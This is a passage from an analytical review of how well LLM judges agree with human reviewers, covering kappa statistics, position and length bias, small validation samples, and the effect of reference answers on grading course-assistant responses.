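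If chance agreement is one third, the best judge's kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. For this judge, including ties therefore accounts for about half of the 34-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for the other half.

This also corrects the chance agreement of 0.69 given earlier for the same judge, which came from combining its raw agreement of 0.849 and its kappa of 0.511 in one formula. With two labels, chance agreement that high would require both raters to prefer the same position in about 81% of pairs. The judge's kappa is lower than the 0.71 in EUDAIMONIA because the judge agreed with people less often once ties counted, not because chance agreement was higher.

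The audit also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact skewed labels do. Chance agreement is lower with three balanced labels than with two. If chance alone explained the gaps, MT-Bench would have the smallest gap of the three benchmarks, at about 8 or 9 points.

The audit's advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still sound, but the 39 points don't measure how much of the raw agreement is due to chance. A team that reports both figures should calculate them on the same answers.

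### Order, repetition and length

Judges that compare two answers sometimes favour one because of its position. Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 for two answers to each question and showing each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because the two answers were often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict stayed the same in 99% of cases.

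In *Reliability without Validity*, reversing the order of the two answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench, which pairs answers from different models, and 17% on JudgeBench. The two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench.

The audit also measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first position. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between repeated verdicts on the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points and an alpha of 0.988. Running a judge several times shows whether its verdicts are stable, but a stable judge may be making the same mistake each time.

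An average can also hide bias in individual verdicts. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 points but changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order of the answers changed. Some changes favoured the first position and some the second, so they largely cancelled out.

A judge that scores one response at a time can't have this kind of position bias, but the result on repeatability still applies to it. If a judge wrongly treats five working days as the deadline for a student to request a deferral, it will probably pass a response with that deadline on every run.

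Judges may also rate answers higher for being longer. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

The 2026 audit found almost no sign of this. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is encouraging, but the two studies measured different things. A judge could show no overall preference for long answers and still rate padded answers higher. With about 2,400 pairs, random variation alone would often produce larger correlations than these, so they are worth checking with another method. The audit also lists its use of only one prompt and one measure of length as limitations.

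### Small validation samples with high agreement

Several benchmarks from 2026 use an LLM judge for scoring and check it against a small sample of human labels. The kappas between judge and human labels are mostly well above those on MT-Bench.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, models propose formulas to explain scientific data. One judge, which can run the formulas, decides whether each one meets specific scientific requirements, such as never giving a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative. On 135 items, its kappa against the majority vote of five experts was 0.82. A second judge, which compares formulas with a known hidden law on a five-step scale, had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84. A third, which decides whether a model has reproduced a published formula from memory, had a kappa of 0.77. All three kappas were within the range found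 between pairs of experts.

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used written-answer questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. The Portuguese-language model Sabiá-4 broke each official answer into yes/no criteria and judged whether a response met them. For a question on how muscles contract, one criterion was whether the response mentioned that the cross-bridges between two proteins separate. Two human reviewers applied the same criteria to 55 responses, which gave 200 decisions. The judge's kappa was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. Most of the judge's errors were lenient.

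The BLUEX v2 figures are less certain than they look. Even if all 200 decisions were independent, the interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.82, but the decisions came from only 11 exam questions. Santos and colleagues improved the judge's prompt over several rounds by studying where it disagreed with human labels. If they used the same 200 decisions for this, the judge would probably do worse on new ones.

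The highest kappas come from *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI maths tutors that talk to simulated students. After each session, the student tries a new problem, and the judge decides whether the student's response shows understanding. The judge is given the correct answer and the misconception the tutor was trying to fix. Four judge models had kappas of 0.79 to 0.91 against the majority of three reviewers on 100 "clean" dialogues, and 0.74 to 0.87 on 100 borderline ones. On the clean dialogues, a strict text match with the correct answer had a kappa of only 0.18.

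The reviewers agreed with each other much less, with average kappas of 0.51 and 0.55. A judge can agree with the majority more than the reviewers agree with each other, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. If three people each err independently on 10% of yes/no decisions, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The reviewers could also answer "partial", which counted as a fail in the comparison with the judge. Some of their disagreements may have been between "partial" and "no", which would not affect the majority verdict.

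These kappas also depend on very few bad answers. In the clean set, the reviewers failed 12 of the 100 dialogues. GPT-5-mini, the study's default judge, caught 10 of those and wrongly failed one good dialogue, which gives a kappa of 0.85. If it had missed two more of the 12, kappa would have been 0.73.

The table compares what each judge had to decide.

| Study | Question for the judge | What the judge could check against | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
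|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*** (validity) | Does the formula meet this requirement? | Results from running the formula | 0.82 | Range that includes 0.82 |
| **Santos and colleagues** | Does the response meet this criterion? | A criterion taken from the official answer | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.82 |
| **Lee and colleagues** | Does the response show understanding? | The correct answer | 0.74 to 0.91 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
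| ***Reliability without Validity*** (MT-Bench) | Which response is better? | Nothing beyond the question and responses | 0.38 to 0.51 | About 0.43 to 0.49 |

Judges agreed with people more when the question was narrow or when the judges had something definite to check against. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and samples, so the table alone doesn't show how much the narrow criteria helped. *MisconceptDialogue* used quite a broad criterion, "shows understanding", so knowing the correct answer probably helped more there than narrowness did.

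The 21-judge audit offers a better comparison, because the same models judged both MT-Bench and JudgeBench with the same kind of prompt. The best kappa rose from 0.511 on MT-Bench to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively correct or incorrect, but the worst fell from 0.376 to 0.271. A definite right answer makes higher agreement possible, but only for judges that can recognise it.

Narrow criteria can also omit something important without lowering agreement. The BLUEX v2 reviewers and the judge used the same criteria, which Sabiá-4 had written. If Sabiá-4 left out an important part of an official answer, both would ignore it and still agree. The kappa of 0.69 therefore measures how well the judge applies the criteria, and a developer would need to check separately whether the criteria are right.

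### Applying benchmark results to a new use

A developer choosing a judge for a university help desk could use these studies to rule out some candidates. A model that barely beats guessing on JudgeBench is a poor choice for checking maths, and one that strongly favours answers in a particular position shouldn't compare two versions of an assistant unless it sees each pair of answers in both orders. It is harder to predict from a good result how well a judge will perform at the help desk.

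The benchmarks with high kappas had an official answer, a known formula or a test the judge could run. At the help desk, the judge might have only the question and the response. A kappa of 0.82 on scientific formulas doesn't show whether the judge would detect an error in a deferral deadline, such as confusing two working days with five.

Benchmark answers may also be easier to tell apart. The six models in MT-Bench varied widely in quality, but a developer testing a prompt change is usually comparing two similar versions. GPT-4's 70% agreement with humans on closely matched models is a better guide here than its overall 85%.

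Researchers often remove messy cases before they validate a judge. Lee and colleagues started with 2,250 tutoring dialogues. Automatic filters removed nearly half, and another model then picked out the 100 clean ones. Even the borderline set excluded dialogues where the tutor gave away the answer or the speakers badly confused their roles. A live assistant's conversations aren't filtered this way, so its judge must also score half-finished questions and conversations that change subject.

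A small sample may contain none of the mistakes that matter most. If one response in 200 gives a student a wrong deadline, a random sample of 100 responses has about a 61% chance of including no such mistake. The judge could then agree with the reviewers on every response, and its ability to catch a wrong deadline would still be untested.

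## Studies of assistants that answer organisational and task questions

Students ask course assistants organisational questions, about dates, rules and procedures, and task questions, about the exercise they are working on. Answers to organisational questions look easier to judge, since an exam date is right or wrong, while a useful hint about a proof can take several forms. Very few studies have measured an LLM judge's agreement with human reviewers separately for the two types, partly because researchers often remove organisational questions from their data. For example, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues dropped questions about lecture logistics before they built a calculus assistant from 2,738 student questions (*AI Meets Mathematics Education*, 2026).

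### The BiWi AI Tutor

The BiWi AI Tutor answers questions about a German education-science course for student teachers. It runs on GPT-3.5-turbo and retrieves passages from lecture slides, seminar texts and one organisational document. In *Retrieval-Augmented Chatbots for Scalable Educational Support in Higher Education* (2025), Soliman, Kotte and colleagues tested it on 60 questions, 20 from each kind of material. The course instructors wrote the questions and the correct answers. Five instructors and GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, then marked every response correct or incorrect.

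Soliman and colleagues almost certainly gave GPT-4 the true answers. They don't print the prompt, but they took it from LangChain, a software library whose standard question-answering prompt has the model grade a response against a true answer. Their dataset also stored a true answer next to each response. If a student asked when the exam was, GPT-4 would only have had to compare two dates.

| | Lecture | Seminar | Organisational |
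|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and single instructors, range of kappa** | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.82 |
| **GPT-4 and single instructors, average kappa** | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| **GPT-4 and the instructors' majority, kappa** | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| **Fleiss' kappa among the instructors** | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

On organisational questions, GPT-4 had its lowest average agreement with individual instructors but agreed perfectly with their majority judgement. The instructors also agreed least with each other on these questions.

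The differences in the third row come from very few answers. GPT-4 and the majority disagreed on two lecture answers, one seminar answer and no organisational answers. These counts follow from the kappas. According to the paper, the majority passed 16 lecture answers and 15 seminar answers. Those numbers can't produce the reported kappas of 0.69 and 0.85, but swapping the totals gives both values.

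### Reconstructing the organisational verdicts

Soliman and colleagues don't publish the individual verdicts, so the table below is a reconstruction from each instructor's kappa. GPT-4 and the majority of instructors gave a failing verdict to the same three of the 20 organisational answers, and very few combinations of verdicts fit each kappa.

| | Both fail | Only GPT-4 fails | Only the instructor fails | Both pass | Raw agreement | Kappa |
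|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructor 1** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 75% | 0.42 |
| **Instructors 2 and 4 (each)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 75% | 0.14 |
| **Instructors 3 and 5 (each)** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 95% | 0.83 |

The reported kappas are 0.41, 0.13 and 0.82, which match if Soliman and colleagues cut off the decimals instead of rounding. A kappa of 0.13 would also fit if the instructor failed nine answers, two of which GPT-4 also failed. No other counts fit the other two rows.

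Instructors 1, 2 and 4 each agreed with GPT-4 on 15 answers. Instructor 1 has a higher kappa than the other two because they each failed only one of the three answers that GPT-4 failed, while instructor 1 failed all three.

The reconstruction can also reproduce the Fleiss' kappa of 0.15, as can versions with the nine-fail alternative. The five instructors gave 24 fails, 11 of them to the three answers that the majority failed. The other 13 were spread over 11 or 12 answers, nearly always one per answer. On average, two instructors agreed on 69% of the answers, and chance alone would give 64% because most answers passed.

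So at least one instructor failed 14 or 15 of the 20 answers, which is surprising for questions that should be answerable from a single document. The scale had no middle score, so perhaps some instructors failed incomplete answers and others passed them.

If GPT-4 had passed just one of the three bad answers, kappa would have fallen from 1 to 0.77. Catching all three is also weak evidence of how many bad answers GPT-4 would catch in general, because the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 29% to 100%.

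Soliman and colleagues later added a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. GPT-4 then judged all 20 organisational answers correct, and the share of correct answers across all 60 questions rose from 82% to 87%. The instructors had marked only the earlier answers, so GPT-4's judgements are the only evidence of the improvement.

### Comparing a judge with a majority vote

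GPT-4 could match the instructors' majority vote perfectly and still have a kappa of 0.13 with two of the instructors, because a majority vote overrides individual verdicts. In the reconstruction, each of those two instructors disagreed with GPT-4 on five answers and was outvoted every time.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose half of the answers are good, each reviewer mislabels 20% of the answers independently of the others, and the judge mislabels 5%.

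| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Two reviewers** | 68% | 0.36 |
| **Judge and one reviewer** | 77% | 0.54 |
| **Judge and a majority of three** | 86% | 0.71 |
| **Judge and a majority of five** | 90% | 0.80 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three of its rows. Its kappa rises because the human labels become more accurate. The majority label from five people is wrong on only about 6% of answers. The same effect helps explain the high kappas that Lee and colleagues found on tutoring dialogues.

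It is therefore misleading to conclude that a judge is better than a person because its kappa with a majority is higher than the kappa between two people. A fairer test, which Zheng and colleagues also ran, compares single reviewers with the majority too. On the BiWi organisational questions, the majority's labels were identical to GPT-4's, so the instructors' kappas with the majority were the same as their kappas with GPT-4, from 0.13 to 0.82. GPT-4 matched the panel's majority better than any instructor did, even though each instructor's own vote counted towards the majority. This favours GPT-4 only to a limited extent, because GPT-4 could compare each response with an answer the instructors had written.

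A majority vote removes mistakes only if reviewers make different ones. If all five instructors mistake last year's exam date for this year's, they will all approve an answer that gives it. The majority can also outvote a reviewer who is right. This is a particular risk with organisational questions, because one member of staff may know about a rule change before the others do.

The choice of comparison also depends on whom the judge would replace. Universities rarely have five people read each answer. If one staff member normally checks the assistant's answers, the kappas with single instructors better indicate how often the judge and that person would disagree.

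### Organisational questions without a reference answer

GPT-5.4 was the judge for JAMN Bot, the exam-deferral assistant. Farinas and colleagues gave it the retrieved passages but don't mention giving it the reference answers, so the judging appears to have been reference-free. They compared its scores with the median of three human scores.

| | Human average | Judge average | Exact matches | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
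|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groundedness** | 1.632 | 1.667 | 28 of 39 | 0.400 | 0.87 |
| **Correctness** | 1.240 | 1.442 | 18 of 43 | 0.144 | 0.60 |

All the kappas use linear weights. The judge gave higher scores than the reviewers, mainly on correctness. Skewed scores can't explain its low kappa on groundedness, because the reviewers' kappas with each other averaged 0.87 on the same answers. Comparing the judge's scores with the reviewers' median should have raised its kappa.

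Missing passages explain only part of the disagreement on correctness. In a separate test, the search step returned a relevant passage for 32 of the 43 questions. The judge and the reviewers gave different correctness scores to 25 answers. At most 11 of these were answers to questions without a relevant passage, so the judge had a relevant passage for at least 14. Without a reference answer, a judge still has to work out from the passage what a correct answer would contain.

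Farinas and colleagues then repeated the comparison with better answers from the full-precision version of Llama 3.2 3B. The deployed assistant used a compressed copy, which takes fewer resources to run. With the full-precision version, the judge's kappa on correctness rose to 0.463, and exact matches rose from 18 to 30 of 43. Kappa on groundedness stayed about the same, at 0.389, although the reviewers agreed less with each other on the new answers.

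The paper concludes that the judge agrees more with people on correctness when the answers are better. The increase in exact matches is too large to dismiss as noise, but the two set-ups also used different hosting providers and retrieval code, so the cause is uncertain.

The reviewers' average correctness score was 0.19 points higher for the full-precision model than for the compressed one, while the judge's was only about 0.04 points higher. A university that wanted to save money by compressing the model, and relied on the judge, would have concluded that compression barely reduced accuracy.

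LLM judges agreed with humans much more closely in a study of a chatbot for a company's seminar shop. In *Development and Application of an LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation Method*, Dünschede (2025) had the judges give pass/fail verdicts on five criteria, including correctness and relevance. The verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.918 against human ratings. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails. The score for fails combines the share of the judge's fails that humans also rated as fails with the share of human-rated fails that the judge found. The score for passes is calculated the same way.

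When the judge and the reviewers fail the same share of answers, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one. A macro-F1 of 0.918 then gives a kappa of about 0.84. Dünschede's judges failed slightly more answers than the reviewers did, so this is only an estimate. The macro-F1 may be somewhat too high, because Dünschede chose the method after comparing many set-ups with human ratings.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Dünschede still found human review important for telling severe failures from minor ones. A help desk would need that distinction too, since a wrong deadline does more harm than a missing link.

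### Questions about programming exercises

Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, used 170 questions that students had asked about Python exercises. An expert wrote a reference answer to each question. The judge compared each response with the reference and scored it from 0 to 5 on how well it covered the main teaching points. A score of 3 or more meant the response was fit to show to a student.

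On 100 responses, the judge gave the same score as an expert 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. The linear-weighted kappa was 0.655. Van Mullem and colleagues had refined the judge's prompt on the same 100 responses, so the judge would probably do a little worse on new ones. Only one expert scored each response, so there is no human–human kappa for comparison.

The expert and the judge also both saw only the reference answer and the response, not the student's question. In one example, a student's program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. The response explained this, as the reference did, and added that the program should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. The expert and the judge both gave it 4 points and noted the extra remark. But the remark identified a second real error that the reference answer had missed, since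 the exercise asked for a rounded distance and the student's program cut off the decimals.

The kappa of 0.655 therefore measures how consistently the judge compares two texts, and it depends on the reference answer being complete. Gaps in the reference answers may also have affected the scores of real teachers. Van Mullem and colleagues had the judge score 134 replies educators had sent students during the course. The average score was 2.9, and about 35% of the replies scored below 3, making them unfit to show a student. Some of these were probably rushed, but others may have raised valid points that the reference left out.

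Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 forum questions from a data science course at Berkeley for *EduMod-LLM*. The questions covered concepts, assignments and logistics, so the data allowed a direct comparison of question types. Two experienced teaching assistants scored the answers to 180 of the questions for factuality, relevance and style. The best judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave exactly the same score as the teaching assistants more than 70% of the time on each criterion, and close to 90% of the time on factuality.

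Mittal and colleagues report no kappa and no separate results for logistics questions, and they don't say whether the judge saw a reference answer. Exact match is hard to interpret because scores were close to the maximum. When DeepSeek-V3 scored eight systems on all 1,000 questions, the lowest average style score was 2.98 out of 3, so at least 98% of that system's answers must have received full marks. If the teaching assistants were nearly as generous, a judge that gave every answer full marks could have matched them just as often.

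### Tutors that give hints

Some programming assistants give hints rather than solutions, so a judge has to assess teaching as well as accuracy. *SocraticRepair* (2026) describes a tutor that helps students find bugs in their code. A third-year computer science student and an LLM judge each scored 40 of the tutor's messages. Their linear-weighted kappa was 0.81 for technical correctness and 0.66 for how well the feedback adapted to the student. Their unweighted kappa was 0.83 on the yes/no question of whether the tutor gave away the answer too early.

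These figures are high for such broad criteria, but they come from comparing the judge with a single student. With 40 messages, the difference between 0.81 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance.

*ExplainRoute* (2026) used more reviewers and gave them the same information as the judge. Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course scored 200 tutor responses, which came from five versions of a tutor each answering 40 student explanations. Neither the teaching assistants nor the judge saw the experts' notes on each case. The quadratic-weighted kappa between the teaching assistants was only 0.32 for the overall score, but 0.71 for whether the student could act on the response and 0.57 for whether the tutor had diagnosed the problem correctly. On the other three criteria, almost every response scored close to 5 out of 5, which left too little variation for a useful kappa.

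The study reports a Spearman correlation of 0.57 between the judge's and the teaching assistants' overall scores. This measure compares only ranks, so it does not reflect that the judge scored responses 0.27 points lower on average. Most of that gap came from one version of the tutor with a component removed, which the teaching assistants scored 3.92 and the judge scored 2.82. Developers relying on the judge would have concluded that the component was far more important than the teaching assistants thought.

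### Written assignments

Gray and Fragoso-Diaz (2026), in *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing*, had a judge grade students' work instead of an assistant's answers. They collected 69 student papers on ethical problems at work, such as harassment and nepotism, from an engineering economics course. Two instructors graded each paper from 0 to 4 and then agreed on a joint grade. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, graded the papers using a rubric and sample papers written to illustrate each grade.

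Gray and Fragoso-Diaz expected a kappa above 0.6 and got 0.17, or 0.25 with quadratic weights. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.128. (Their abstract swaps the figures for kappa and alpha, but the confusion matrix confirms this order.)

ChatGPT was much stricter than the instructors. It gave a lower grade to 38 papers, the same grade to 29 and a higher grade to two. Of the 30 papers that the instructors had graded "excellent", ChatGPT graded 12 "fair".

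ChatGPT's strictness explains only part of the low kappa. Its average grade was about 0.7 points below the instructors'. Adding that difference to all of its grades would raise the quadratic-weighted kappa only to about 0.37, so ChatGPT and the instructors also disagreed about which papers were better. The instructors gave 63 of the 69 papers a 3 or a 4, and such a narrow range also tends to lower kappa. The study doesn't report how well the two instructors agreed before they discussed their grades, so it is unclear whether another instructor would have matched their grades much better than ChatGPT did.

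### Comparing the studies

| Study | Questions or work | What the judge could check against | Scale | Sample | Human label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soliman and colleagues** | Organisational | True answers | Pass/fail | 20 | Majority of five | 1.00 |
| **Soliman and colleagues** | Lecture and seminar content | True answers | Pass/fail | 20 each | Majority of five | 0.69 and 0.85 |
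| **Van Mullem and colleagues** | Programming exercises | Reference answers | 0 to 5, linear weights | 100 | One expert | 0.655 |
| **Farinas and colleagues** (groundedness) | Organisational | Retrieved passages | 0 to 2, linear weights | 39 | Median of three | 0.400 |
| **Gray and Fragoso-Diaz** | Ethics papers | Rubric and sample papers | 0 to 4, quadratic weights | 69 | Joint grade of two | 0.25 |
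| **Farinas and colleagues** (correctness) | Organisational | Retrieved passages | 0 to 2, linear weights | 43 | Median of three | 0.144 |

Organisational questions appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, so the type of question doesn't predict kappa by itself. Newer judge models don't explain the pattern either, since GPT-4, the judge in the BiWi study, is much older than GPT-5.4, the judge for JAMN Bot.

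In the table, judges with a reference answer had kappas of 0.655 or more, while judges without one had 0.400 or less. The 0.463 for correctness on JAMN Bot's full-precision answers is also well below 0.655. A reference probably helps a lot with local facts such as deadlines, but BiWi and JAMN Bot also differ in the number of reviewers, the scoring scale and the assistant that wrote the answers. To isolate the effect of the reference, a study would have to give the same judge the same answers with and without it, and none of these did.

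The scale may explain part of the gap. On correctness, JAMN Bot's reviewers disagreed over whether answers deserved a 1 or a 2, and a pass/fail scale might remove that distinction. Farinas and colleagues have published their individual scores, so other researchers could recompute kappa with 1 and 2 combined.

The BiWi study holds the judge, the reviewers and the scale constant across question types. However, its lecture and seminar questions are about course content, not exercises, so it doesn't compare organisational questions with task questions. With 20 questions of each type, it also could have detected only a very large difference.

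The judges were too generous with JAMN Bot's answers but too strict with the seminar chatbot, the Java tutor and the ethics papers. A developer therefore can't take a correction for the judge's leniency on one assistant and apply it to another, even when both answer organisational questions.

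## Judging with and without a reference answer

Researchers have measured how much a reference answer helps by having the same judge grade the same answers with and without one, mostly in finance, physics and news. A correct reference helped most when the judge could not have answered the question on its own, and a wrong reference could be worse than none.

### Why a reference helps

A judge with a reference answer only has to compare the response with it, while a judge without one must first work out its own answer, by solving the problem or recalling the fact.

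In the help-desk example, the assistant gave a deadline of five working days when the real one was two. A judge that also takes the deadline to be five days will pass the response, while one that takes it to be ten will fail it, which is the right verdict for the wrong reason. Both would fail a response that gave the correct deadline. A judge that doesn't know the answer therefore lets errors through mainly when it makes the same mistake as the assistant. Shared mistakes are quite likely, since language models learn from much of the same text, and a team may even use the same model as assistant and judge.

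Often the judge has no firm answer of its own and assumes the response is correct. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without reference answers. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run.

A judge can also be misled by a response even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues noticed this in 2023, when GPT-4 compared answers to maths questions. With the default prompt, it gave the wrong verdict in 14 of 20 cases, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to reason before giving a verdict cut the failures to 6, but its reasoning often repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve each problem before it saw the answers. Adding that solution to the judge's prompt as a reference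 cut the failures to 3. They called this reference-guided grading, and MT-Bench still uses it for maths and reasoning questions.

The method keeps the response from misleading the judge, but it can't give the judge knowledge it lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references GPT-4 wrote for 40 of these questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

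A judge's own guess may also lead it to reject correct answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in answers to short factual questions. It wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it saw the question too. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to think of an answer, which it treated as the reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so other explanations are possible.

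### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge needs to know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each response correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because people had already graded the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

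The table gives the kappa between each judge and the human labels when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
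| **Phi 4** | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| **Yi 1.5 34B** | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, a judge's agreement with people was close to chance on questions it had answered wrongly itself. A human-written reference raised kappa to at least 0.56 for every judge. The small Qwen model with a reference agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one.

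Each judge graded the same responses under all three conditions, so a change in the base rate can't explain the improvement. More surprisingly, GPT-4o with a human reference has a higher kappa on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. The base rate may explain this difference, because the two sets contain different responses and probably have different shares of correct answers.

Using its own answer as the reference helped GPT-4o compare two responses only when that answer was correct. Kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. On the others, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 with its own answer but rose to 0.83 with a human reference.

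A reference answer must be correct, but a human does not have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues used all five judges to compare several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| **Written by an expert** | 0.69 |
| **Written by GPT-4o and checked by a person** | 0.61 |
| **Taken from an unrelated question** | 0.50 |
| **None** | 0.46 |
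| **Expert answer edited to be wrong** | 0.21 |

Judges could mostly ignore an irrelevant reference. A slightly wrong one was much more harmful because it led them to mark correct responses as wrong. Judges occasionally detected the error and disregarded the reference, but developers can't rely on this. For a help desk, an outdated reference is therefore a bigger risk than a missing one.

Checking a model's answers takes less work than writing new ones. The financial professionals needed about an hour to write and verify each question with its answer, so a team could save a lot of time by having staff correct a model's drafts.

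The human graders also had the expert references, so part of their agreement with the judges reflects shared information. If a reference left out an acceptable answer, both the graders and the judges could have rejected it. Krumdick and colleagues also excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Their judge models are now old, and current models could answer more of the finance questions themselves, but a newer model has no better access to a university's own deadlines.

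### Correct and false solutions in physics

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, ran a similar test with more recent judges. They used 1,151 school and textbook questions with answers written by GPT-3.5, and took the majority mark of three people as correct. Five models marked every answer first without a solution, then with the official solution, and then with a false one. One of the models made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for instance by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten.

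The table shows the average difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

| Judge | Blind | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

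A single human marker was off by 5.1% on average. The official solution brought every judge closer to that figure, but the gains were small compared with those in *No Free Labels*. This fits the explanation that a reference matters less when the judge can solve the problem. Most of these questions were worth one or two marks, and the judges' quadratic-weighted kappas were already between 0.78 and 0.87 without the official solution, rising to between 0.85 and 0.91 with it.

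The false solutions distorted the judges' marks far more. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the judges deducted about 29% to 60% of the marks on average. They were partly following instructions, because the prompt required a strict comparison with the solution. But it also required them to credit a correct alternative, and in most cases they evidently did not check the physics themselves.

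A false solution harmed the judges' ranking of the answers less, with weighted kappas still between 0.67 and 0.82. A team that only wanted to rank the answers could therefore miss the problem, even though many students would have lost marks for correct work.

When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges the official solution, they also gave them a stricter system message, which could account for some of the improvement between the first two columns. The three human markers had also worked from the same reference answers that the judges later received.

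The judges also marked 771 answers to university exam questions, for which the researchers could not provide solutions. The average error was 20% to 25%, and the weighted kappas were between 0.55 and 0.66. These questions usually carried more marks and required several steps, so the lower agreement does not isolate the effect of the missing solutions.

### Questions with many good answers

Exam questions often have one correct answer, but a request for advice or a summary has many good ones. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether references still help when there are many good answers. Eleven open models judged pairs of responses from five datasets labelled with human preferences. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references.

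Simply adding a reference to an existing prompt raised average accuracy only slightly, from 72.3% to 74.0%. Shi and colleagues then wrote a prompt explaining how to use the reference, for instance to check facts and numbers. With it, accuracy reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their own prompt without a reference. Because each pair appeared in both orders, chance agreement is 50%, so these two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.58 and 0.47.

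Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral-Nemo improved from 63.7% to 73.2%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one mid-sized Qwen model got slightly worse. So a reference from GPT-4o seems to help mainly by supplying information that weaker judges lack. Judges at the level of GPT-4o or above would need references from a better source. Shi and colleagues found that human-edited references improved these judges too, though they tested this on only one dataset.

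The gains also varied by dataset. On MT-Bench, the best prompt with a reference reached 76.7%, but a different prompt without one reached 76.5%. The improvement was larger on questions designed to include an attractive response that doesn't follow the instructions.

The successful prompt also included an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which could be a problem for a teaching assistant. In the programming study by Van Mullem and colleagues, one response pointed out a real error that was not in the reference, and a judge with this instruction might have marked it down.

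Kumar and colleagues found a case where references did this kind of harm. Their judge looked for factual errors in news summaries and in short answers to factual questions. They gave it the source text, a reference answer, both or neither. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items the judge flagged and the share of good items it did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

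| Judge could check against | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| **Source text** | 0.769 | 0.852 |
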